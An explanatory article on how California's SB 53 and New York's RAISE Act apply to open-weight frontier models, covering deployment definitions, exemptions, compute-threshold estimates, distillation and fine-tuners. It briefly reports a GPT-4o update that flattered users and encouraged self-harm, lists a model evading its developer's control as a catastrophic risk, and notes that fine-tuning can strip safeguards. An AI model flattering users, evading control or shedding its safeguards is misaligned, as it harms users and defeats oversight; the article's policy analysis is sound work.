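# How California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to open-weight frontier models

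## The two laws and what an open-weight release is

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on the safety of the largest AI models. They require the companies that build these models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act, short for Responsible AI Safety and Education, takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York rewrote its law in March 2026 to follow California's, so the two texts are nearly identical.

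Both laws concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Neither law exempts models that the public can download. But it is easier to see how several of the duties apply to a company that runs its model on its own servers, where it can monitor, correct or withdraw the model.

### What it means to release the weights

An AI model of this kind consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program turns an input, such as a question, into a useful output. SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a model weight similarly, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

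Many companies keep their models' weights private. Customers use the model through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests, and they receive only its answers. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places both arrangements on a spectrum from models reserved for a company's internal use to releases of weights, training data and code together, and treats making the weights public as the critical dividing line. An open-weight developer may still keep its training data and code private, and may attach a licence that restricts what users do with the model.

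In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit openness with spreading research and power more widely. They give the example of R1, a near-frontier model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose release let outsiders study its safety. But the paper is mainly about what a developer loses by releasing a model openly.

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take the model back. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download over 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, by Casper and colleagues' count. Taking down the official file would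 make the model harder to find, but existing copies would still work and their holders could keep sharing them.

The developer also usually cannot see what people do with the copies. A company that serves a model through an API can check who its customers are, look for misuse and cut off offenders. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that after a model is downloaded, there is no central point from which to monitor its use. The developer can still gather indirect evidence by looking at abuse of a comparable model that it hosts, tracking modified versions that people post publicly, or sharing warnings with other companies. It can also try to embed a watermark or fingerprint in the model so that investigators can trace derivatives, although such marks are harder to sustain once the weights are released. These methods can reveal types of misuse, but they do not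 detect most individual uses.

Anyone with the weights can retrain them. Fine-tuning, or further training on a comparatively small set of examples, is the usual way to adapt a model to a new task, and it works just as well for removing the model's safeguards. Filters outside the model are even easier to remove because the user can choose not to run them. Researchers have tried to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites work in which fewer than 100 training examples undid such protections. Removing dangerous material from the training data beforehand seems more robust, but the results are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering sharply reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, and another that found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard,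 so a developer can only hope to make removing it laborious.

Closed models are also vulnerable, since users can get around their safeguards with prompts. Most people who download an open-weight model will not tamper with it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many lack the skill or the motive, and that the concern is a small number of determined malicious actors. Retraining also complicates legal responsibility. An open-weight model often passes between several parties in several jurisdictions, and each downstream developer (anyone other than the original developer who modifies or builds on the weights) may change it, so it can be hard to say whose model it was if the result does harm.

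### How the laws came about

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate frontier models. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 lacks: safety measures before training began, annual outside audits, penalties tied to the cost of computing power, and the capability to shut a model down completely. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The objection is understandable, because a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's machine.

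Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on firmer evidence. He did not cite openness as a reason for the veto.

That September he had asked academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a working group. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 17 June 2025 and took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more disclosure by developers, whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation, a system for reporting harmful events, and thresholds that the state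 could revise as the technology changed.

Much of this went into SB 53. Its provision on third-party evaluation is weak: a large developer must describe how it approaches the use of outside assessors, but the law does not require an audit. Newsom's complaint about size had less effect. SB 53 still selects models by computing power, though the legislature added a finding that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and call for further legislation. The governor approved the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

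New York's RAISE Act passed both houses on 12 June 2025 but did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). She signed it on 19 December, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). Hochul wrote that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and she made her approval conditional on amendments, to which the legislature agreed.

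The amendment replaced the RAISE Act's entire operative text. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the legislature passed it on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison by the law firm Cooley, lists what was removed, including a requirement for a yearly independent audit and a ban on large developers deploying a model where that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An open-weight developer could not have corrected its judgement of that risk after release. Neither law now forbids a release on the ground that the model is too dangerous, although a large developer must keep the commitments in its own published framework. Commentary from 2025 often describes the earlier version of the RAISE Act.

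Congress could still displace both laws. The White House urged it to do so in March 2026, but Cooley advised developers to prepare to comply unless Congress or a court acts.

### Catastrophic risk

Most of the duties depend on one definition, which is the same in SB 53 and in the amended RAISE Act as printed by the New York State Senate (2026). A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and if the developer's handling of a frontier model (its development, storage, use or deployment) would contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or loss above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

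- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, either a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its frontier developer or user.

The scale of harm and the kind of conduct must both be present. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary blurs this by listing the deaths and damage as one item and the kinds of conduct as separate items, as though any one of them were enough. Wiley's alert qualifies the evasion of control with language about "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the statute uses only to define critical safety incidents. It is therefore safer to draft compliance documents from the statute than from summaries.

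The developer's deployment of the model need only contribute materially to the harm, so the definition can cover a disaster that a stranger causes with a downloaded copy. If the model guides someone through making a pathogen, it doesn't matter how closely that person directs it. A cyberattack, however, counts only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. On the plain wording, if a criminal uses a downloaded model as a programming assistant and runs the attack himself, the attack falls outside the definition, however large the damage.

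Both laws also exclude some risks. A developer need not count risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the statutes' term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model), risks from lawful activity of the federal government, or harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

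### The duties and who bears them

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The table shows what both laws require of frontier developers and large frontier developers.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
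|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | None | Write, publish and follow a document on how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk |
| Transparency report | Publish basic facts about a new or substantially modified model by the time of deployment | Add summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Incident report | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Nothing further |
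| Internal-use summaries | None | Send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models |
| Ban on false statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Make none about following the framework either |

Both laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A critical safety incident is one of four kinds of event, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

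Each law imposes a few duties that the other does not. California protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, but New York dropped its equivalent in the rewrite. New York makes large frontier developers register and pay towards the cost of supervision.

In California, the incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services (OES). In New York, they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives its name as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT). Members of the public can report suspected incidents to either office. DIGIT can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, but OES has no comparable authority. Both states exempt these filings from public-records requests and promise only anonymised annual summaries, with the first due in 2027 in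 California and 2028 in New York. Outsiders judging a developer's compliance therefore have to rely mainly on its framework and transparency reports.

Each state's attorney general enforces these duties and can sue for civil penalties. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Both penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that releases a model without a transparency report breaks the law in either state but faces no civil penalty under either statute.

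## Whether either law exempts openly released weights

Neither law exempts a model because its developer has published the weights. SB 53's definitions and duties contain no exception for open-source or open-weight models, and the RAISE Act does not mention such models. Many open-weight models fall outside both laws because their developers trained them with less computing power than the threshold, and a closed model trained with the same computing power would also fall outside.

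### Releasing weights is deployment

Releasing a model's weights openly very likely counts as deployment under both laws, so the developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases them. SB 53 (in AGORA's copy) and the RAISE Act (in the New York State Senate's print) both define deployment to include making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".

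Posting weights on a site such as Hugging Face counts as deploying the model because it makes them available to third parties. The definition applies regardless of who hosts the file, whether the developer charges for it, what the licence permits or whether the developer could later withdraw it. One third party is enough, so a developer also deploys the model if it gives the weights only to people who accept a licence, or to a single business customer.

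The four purposes fit an open release better than they fit an API. Someone who downloads the weights can use the model, modify it by fine-tuning, copy it and build it into other software. An ordinary API customer can use the model and connect it to other software, but never receives a copy and can modify the model only if the company offers fine-tuning. Because "or" joins the purposes, offering a model for any one of them counts as deployment. If the definition covered APIs but not downloads, "copying" would apply to almost nothing.

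The definition seems to require an act by the developer. If a thief copies the weights and posts them, the developer has not made the model available. New York's bill as introduced, also published by the New York State Senate, defined deployment more broadly. It covered making a model "foreseeably available" to third parties, which might have included leaks the developer should have expected, and it counted the developer's own use of the model as deployment.

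### The exceptions that do exist

The definition's one exception, for access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, plainly covers sending weights to a contractor who tests for dangerous capabilities or a company that helps with training. A developer could try to argue that it also covers a public release, because outside researchers will find flaws in the model. Researchers do study open models, such as DeepSeek's R1, but evaluation would have to be the main reason for the release, and most people who download an open-weight model want to use it or build on it. A licence that permitted commercial use would be evidence against the developer. Calling the release a preview would not help much if anyone could download the model and use it for any purpose.

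A restricted release is harder to classify. If a developer gives the weights to 200 vetted researchers under a licence that allows only safety testing, that looks like access for evaluation, even though the developer cannot recall the copies. The statutes do not define "primary purpose", so a developer that relies on the exception should keep a record of who received the weights and on what terms.

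Section 1426 of New York's act has two further exceptions, both of which depend on who the developer is. One covers accredited colleges and universities in New York State, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. A New York university that trained a frontier model as a research project and published the weights could probably rely on it. A company could not, even if it called its release research, and neither could a university in another state. The other exception covers the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed computing project for research, and an institute that the same state law defines. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that the two laws still differ in some ways after New York's amendments. The academic exception is one difference, since SB 53's definitions and duties contain no equivalent.

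New York's RAISE Act can cover an informal open-source project with no company behind it, because the law's definition of a "person" includes associations, committees and groups of people acting in concert.

Section 1425 limits the RAISE Act to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. This limit is unlikely to exempt an open-weight developer based elsewhere. People in New York can download the weights, and running a copy there presumably counts as operating the model there, whoever runs it. The developer could try to block downloads from the state, but it could not stop other people from sharing copies.

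The remaining sections, 1424 to 1429, cover the act's relation to other laws, penalties, registration and rulemaking, and none of them exempts open models. DIGIT can make rules to implement the act, so it could explain how a particular duty applies to an open release. Exempting open releases altogether would be harder, because a power to implement a law does not normally include a power to remove part of it.

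Developers may also look to the exclusions from catastrophic risk, such as the one for publicly accessible information. That exclusion applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. A company therefore cannot rely on it by arguing that its new model adds no danger because an older open-weight model already gives the same instructions for making a pathogen.

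### What the industry asked for

California's legislators discussed open-weight models while writing SB 53, so the lack of an exemption is unlikely to be an oversight. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July hearing, gives R1 as an example of a modern frontier model. It also notes that outsiders can examine open tools but can easily alter them for harmful purposes.

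The draft before the committee in July contained some wording that suited open models. It required a large developer to describe how it would monitor and respond to critical safety incidents only to the extent that it controlled the model. The committee also proposed that developers disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies they owned and controlled. Its staff explained that nobody can fully shut down an open-weight model, so the disclosure would apply only to developers who had kept control.

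The enacted duties include neither passage. A large developer must describe how it approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", and the text does not limit this to models the developer controls. An open-weight developer therefore has more to explain on this point than it would have had under the July draft.

The evidence that the legislature meant to remove the limit is weak, because the whole list of required contents became shorter at the same time. For a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared a second analysis with the same title. It lists simpler disclosure requirements among the changes that narrowed the bill, and does not connect them with open models.

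Trade associations wanted a broader limit on developers' responsibility. In July the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and other technology groups objected that the bill would require developers to report incidents involving systems they did not control, which the groups called infeasible. The legislature later narrowed some incident categories to cover only events that result in harm. By September CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. They wanted it to exempt frontier developers from duties over models that outsiders had "substantially modified", and to reflect the roles of "downstream developers and open-source models". SB 53's definitions and duties contain no such clause, and neither does the RAISE Act.

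The clause would not have exempted open releases, because a large developer would still have owed a framework and a transparency report for the model it published. It would mainly have mattered if someone else modified a copy of the model and that copy was later involved in an incident. It would also have been hard to apply, because the associations' letter did not define a substantial modification. A short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while changing almost nothing else. If that counted as substantial, the developer would have had no duties over the copies most likely to do harm, but if it did not, the clause would have given open-weight developers little protection.

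New York's act has a weaker provision, section 1427, under which a large frontier developer may still argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. An open-weight developer could point to whoever removed the safeguards. But the attorney general's penalties are for failing to publish, report or follow a framework, or for making false statements, so blaming someone else for the harm does not excuse a missing report.

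SB 53 refers to the open-source community only as a group to consult. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, taking account of input from academics, industry, government and the open-source community. It does not have to review the definition of "deploy". Because the department can only make recommendations, an exemption for open models would need a new law.

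### What New York dropped

The first version of the RAISE Act was much more demanding for open-weight developers. Legislators amended the bill before passing it in June 2025, so a provision in one version may not appear in another.

The bill as passed banned deployment that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). The introduced text defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer would have been responsible for harm inflicted by another person if the developer had made that harm substantially easier or more likely. A company planning an open release would therefore have had to consider what others could do with the model after removing its safeguards. The current act leaves each large developer to set its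 own limits in its framework.

The introduced bill also required a large developer's safety protocol to describe in detail how its tests assessed whether the model could produce critical risk if people misused it, modified it, combined it with other software or used it to create another model. This would have been a significant requirement for open-weight developers, who cannot prevent any of those things after release. To meet it, a developer would probably have had to fine-tune its own model for harmful purposes and measure the result. The current act requires a large developer to describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities but does not expressly require tests on modified versions.

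The introduced bill also required broader incident reporting. A developer had 72 hours to report the theft, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The list did not include deliberate publication. But an open-weight developer might have had to report malicious use of a downloaded copy once it learned of it, even before anyone was hurt. It might likewise have had to report a critical failure of controls that limited modification of the model, which could have covered the discovery that users had defeated the model's protection against harmful fine-tuning. The current act's category for weights applies only when unauthorised access, modification or removal leads to death or bodily injury.

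The first RAISE Act also covered some smaller models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it acquires similar abilities. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the passed bill treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. This matters for open releases because more people can run smaller models on their own hardware. If a company kept its largest model private and published a distilled version, the bill would have covered both. A small company that distilled someone else's model would usually have been exempt, because the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The current act does not mention distillation, so a distilled model counts as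 a frontier model only if it meets the ordinary compute threshold.

Accounts differ on whether the first RAISE Act required audits. The introduced bill certainly did, and Cooley lists a yearly independent audit among the provisions that the 2026 rewrite removed. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the audit was in the introduced bill and did not reach the final law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called audits arguably the most significant difference between the New York bill and SB 53, but its July analysis linked to print A of the bill, and the legislature passed print B. Most likely, legislators removed the audit before passage and some later accounts relied on the older text. The text to check for the first version is Senate bill 6953-B.

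### Is equal treatment right?

The main argument for treating open and closed models alike is that the laws mostly require disclosure. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, made a version of this argument in a letter supporting SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in September. Anthropic welcomed disclosure requirements in place of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates" and wrote that holding all covered models to one standard would stop companies from competing by cutting back their safety programmes. It did not mention open weights, but the same reasoning applies to them. An open-weight developer can explain how it assessed a model before release as easily as any other developer. Neither law requires developers to recall a model after release, which an open-weight developer could not do.

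This argument works well for the transparency report but less well for incident reporting, which depends on finding out what has happened to copies the developer cannot see. Large developers must both publish and follow their frameworks, so an open-weight developer that promises to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model could end up in breach of its own framework.

The opposing view is that the laws ignore how open models change after release. The trade associations made this complaint about SB 53, noting that downstream developers routinely fine-tune models in ways that could increase risk. They concluded that the original developer should have fewer duties. New York's bill, as introduced, instead added a duty to consider such modification in tests before release. New York's approach is more convincing for open weights, because the developer can no longer keep the model private after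 releasing it. As they stand, neither law expressly forbids a large developer from publishing a framework that covers only tests with the safeguards in place.

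## How to tell whether a given release is covered

Whether the laws apply to a release depends mainly on how much computing power went into the model and who used it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define these terms in nearly identical words, so the same questions work for both:

1. Is the model a foundation model?
2. Did training it take more than 10^26 operations?
3. Did the company releasing it use that much computing power itself?
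4. Did the company and its affiliates have gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year?
5. Does the release have a link to the state?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the release normally falls outside both laws. Revenue determines only how many duties a frontier developer has. The link to the state matters mostly under New York's act, because California's has no clause about it.

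These questions apply to each release separately. A company may be a frontier developer because of a closed model and still release a smaller open model that needs no transparency report. SB 53 still applies to smaller models in two minor ways. It encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving them. Its whistleblower provisions, as AGORA reproduces them, also refer to catastrophic risks from any foundation model, so the law protects an employee who manages such risks at a frontier developer and raises concerns about a smaller open model.

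### Foundation models

A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Chatbots and general coding assistants easily meet all three conditions. A model that only predicts the shapes of proteins probably does not, no matter how much computing power its developer used or how useful it might be to someone designing a pathogen.

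The threshold of 10^26 operations limits the laws to the largest models. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes the definition of a foundation model as targeting the largest AI companies, but a small model that runs on a laptop can also meet that definition.

### Estimating training compute

Developers seldom publish the number of operations they used, but anyone can estimate it from two other figures. One is the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or part of a word. The other is the number of active parameters, meaning the weights that the model uses to process each token. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the weights at a time, so their active parameters are far fewer than their total parameters. The usual estimate of training compute, C, is:

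C = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight needed to train on one token. The computer first multiplies by each active weight and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per weight. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, shows how the estimate works. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by 6 gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure Meta published, so the model is below the threshold.

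An invented company, Developer A, will serve as the example from here on. It trains a model with 250 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens:

6 × 250 billion × 100 trillion = 1.5 × 10^26 operations

Developer A has revenue of $2 billion in 2026 and releases its model's weights on 1 March 2027. The model is a general-purpose chatbot, so it is a foundation model. It is also a frontier model because its training compute is one and a half times the threshold.

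Few open-weight models come close to that threshold. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, reportedly has 49 billion active parameters. It would have to be trained on about 340 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, several times what open-weight developers usually report.

### What the estimate leaves out

The formula estimates the compute for a single training run. Both laws also count the compute used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores, can add a great deal of compute.

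Suppose a developer uses 6.5 × 10^25 operations in the initial training of a model with 100 billion active parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model then generates 50 trillion tokens of attempted answers and trains on them. By the same formula, this training takes another 3 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 9.5 × 10^25, just below the threshold. But generating the answers also takes about two operations per active parameter per token, which adds 10^25 and brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, above the threshold.

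The developer should count the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning as well as the compute used to update the model. The statutes include "computing for" reinforcement learning, and the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. It is less clear whether abandoned runs and small experiments count. The reference to "the original training run" suggests that they do not, because they did not produce the released model.

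The computing total also carries over from one version to the next when the same developer makes both. The Chinese company Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training its earlier Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, so the computing for both stages counts. Davis Polk (2025) and HSF Kramer, in *California passes broad safety and transparency law for frontier AI developers* (2025), both read SB 53's threshold as including computing used after the original training run. A company could therefore release one version below the threshold and cross it with an update.

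If a developer does not publish the number of training tokens, an outsider can try to estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. Even if every chip had run at its full 8-bit speed, which never happens in practice, the total would have been about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. That is below the laws' threshold, so the missing token count does not matter for that model. Using less precise arithmetic would not help a developer avoid the threshold, because the laws count integer and floating-point operations alike.

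If a developer publishes neither the number of training tokens nor its hardware use, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the release is covered. Neither law requires a developer to publish its training compute, even in the transparency report. A developer close to the compute threshold should keep a record of every stage of training, since it may later have to explain why it published nothing.

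### Where leading open-weight models stand

The table applies the estimate to open-weight models from ten companies. The parameter and token counts come from the developers' technical reports and model cards. The figures for xAI's models are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used to train AI models. Unless otherwise noted, the estimates in the table leave out reinforcement learning.

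| Model and year of open release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | Below |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 5.1 billion | Not published | At most 1.5 × 10^25, from chip-hours | Below |
| NVIDIA, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B (2025) | 253 billion | 0.15 trillion, added to a Meta model | 2 × 10^23, or 3.8 × 10^25 with Meta's training | Below |
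| xAI, Grok 2 (2025) | Not used | Not used | About 3 × 10^25 | Below |
| xAI, Grok 3 (open release unconfirmed) | Not used | Not used | Several times 10^26 | Above |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 (2025) | 41 billion | Not published | Would need 407 trillion tokens to cross | Unknown, very probably below |
| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | Below |
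| Moonshot, Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion over two stages | 5.9 × 10^24 | Below |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Below |
| Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Flash (2025) | 15 billion | 27 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | Below |

Most of the models are so far below the threshold that the gaps in the estimate make no difference. GLM-5, for example, would need nearly fifteen times as much training compute to cross it. Several of these companies have since released newer models, which need their own calculations.

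Grok 3 is the only model in the table that is above the threshold. When xAI published Grok 2's weights in August 2025, its owner Elon Musk said that Grok 3's would follow in about six months. His statement doesn't establish that xAI released them, but readers can check by looking for the weight files on xAI's official Hugging Face page. Publishing them would count as deploying a frontier model. xAI could still argue that it owes no transparency report, since the laws require one for a "new" or substantially modified model and xAI has offered Grok 3 to customers since February 2025.

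The law defines a frontier model by computing power alone, and by DeepSeek's figures R1 used only about a thirtieth of the amount required. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called R1 a frontier model, but it was using "frontier" in its ordinary sense, for the most capable models of the time.

### Small models distilled from large ones

Knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can keep a capable model below the threshold. Meta said it distilled Llama 4 Maverick from Behemoth, a much larger model it was still training.

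Suppose Developer A distils its covered model into a student with 20 billion active parameters, using 20 trillion tokens generated by the larger model. Training the student takes 2.4 × 10^24 operations. Generating the tokens takes about 10^25, so even if the law counts generation as part of the student's training, the total is only about 1.24 × 10^25. Developer A could release the student's weights without a transparency report.

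The distilled model would cross the threshold only if the teacher's training counted too. The text gives little support for that, because the total it describes is the original training run plus the modifications that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", and distillation doesn't modify the teacher. New York's former rule on distilled models also suggests that the teacher's training doesn't count, because Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that rule as a separate branch of the definition, next to the compute threshold.

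The result is different if the developer starts from the large model's weights. If Developer A deleted some of the weights and retrained the rest, a method called pruning, it would be modifying a preceding foundation model. The original 1.5 × 10^26 operations would then count, and the smaller model would be a frontier model. The same should apply to a compressed copy that stores each weight less precisely.

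The two small models might be equally capable and dangerous, so treating them differently is hard to justify. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI warned that distillation and more efficient training could make compute thresholds obsolete.

### Companies that fine-tune someone else's model

Many people who download an open-weight model change it and publish the result. Suppose Company B, which has never trained a large model, downloads Developer A's weights, uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune them for legal work, and posts its version online. The two companies together have used 1.51 × 10^26 operations, less than 1 percent of them by Company B. Is Company B a frontier developer?

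If Company B fine-tunes Developer A's model, one could argue that the computing power Developer A used counts toward Company B's total. Company B has trained, at least in part, a model that took more than 10^26 operations in total, and the definition of a frontier model expressly includes both the original run and later fine-tuning. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) could suggest this reading, because its summary of the threshold counts modifications "applied to the model" without saying who applies them.

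The alternative reading is that Company B is covered only if it used 10^26 operations itself. The statutes define a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Here "the person" is Company B, which has used 10^24 operations. The definition of a frontier model also counts modifications that "the developer applies", a phrase Orrick's summary omits.

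The second interpretation is much stronger. If training any part of a frontier model were enough, the words "the person has used" would be almost redundant. A supporter of inheritance could reply that they cover unfinished training runs, but "intends to use" already does that.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also understood the definition to require substantial resources, describing a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required". This description is slightly looser than the statute, because a rich company might have access to the computing power without using it, but it does not describe a small business that fine-tunes a downloaded model. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature also refers to not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

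There is also a practical reason. A fine-tuner often cannot find out how much computing power the original developer used. If that total counted toward its own, the fine-tuner might have duties with no way to know it.

Company B is very probably not a frontier developer and has no duties under either law. The main counterargument is that SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. If Company B has no duties, it can remove the model's safeguards and publish the result without a transparency report. That is a real gap, but a court would have to disregard fairly plain words to close it.

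Requiring each developer to use the full amount itself also means that two companies could build a model above the threshold without either being a frontier developer. For example, one company could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another could add 6 × 10^25 more. Both laws add up the revenue of affiliates, but neither has a rule for adding up their computing power. New York's law could still cover two companies that planned this together, because its definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert". SB 53's definitions have no such wording.

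The answer also changes if Company B is already a frontier developer because of some other model. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report for a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model, and neither law expressly requires the developer to have trained the existing model itself. Company B's legal version is still a frontier model because it took 1.51 × 10^26 operations. Read literally, the laws would therefore require Company B to publish a transparency report if its changes were substantial.

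A fine-tuner that is unsure whether it is covered can protect itself with little effort by publishing the report required of smaller frontier developers. The report contains only the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Most of this already appears in an ordinary model card. The uncertainty matters more for a fine-tuner with revenue above $500 million, because as a large frontier developer it would also have to write and follow a framework.

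### Sites that host the weights

The duties fall on frontier developers, so they don't apply to a host that has never trained a frontier model, even if it fits the definition of deploying one. Sites such as Hugging Face fit that definition, as do cloud companies that run a model for their customers. HSF Kramer describes SB 53 as aimed at developers rather than deployers.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether their customers meant to train a covered model, with penalties starting at $50,000. That duty would have applied to renting out computers for training, not to hosting finished weights. SB 53 has no such duty for cluster operators, and none for hosts of finished weights.

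One clause in New York's act might worry hosts. In the New York State Senate's print, section 1428 allows penalties if "any person" deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement. The act never defines a large frontier model, but the clause refers to a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. An ordinary host should therefore be safe from these penalties, though it would help if DIGIT confirmed this in its rules.

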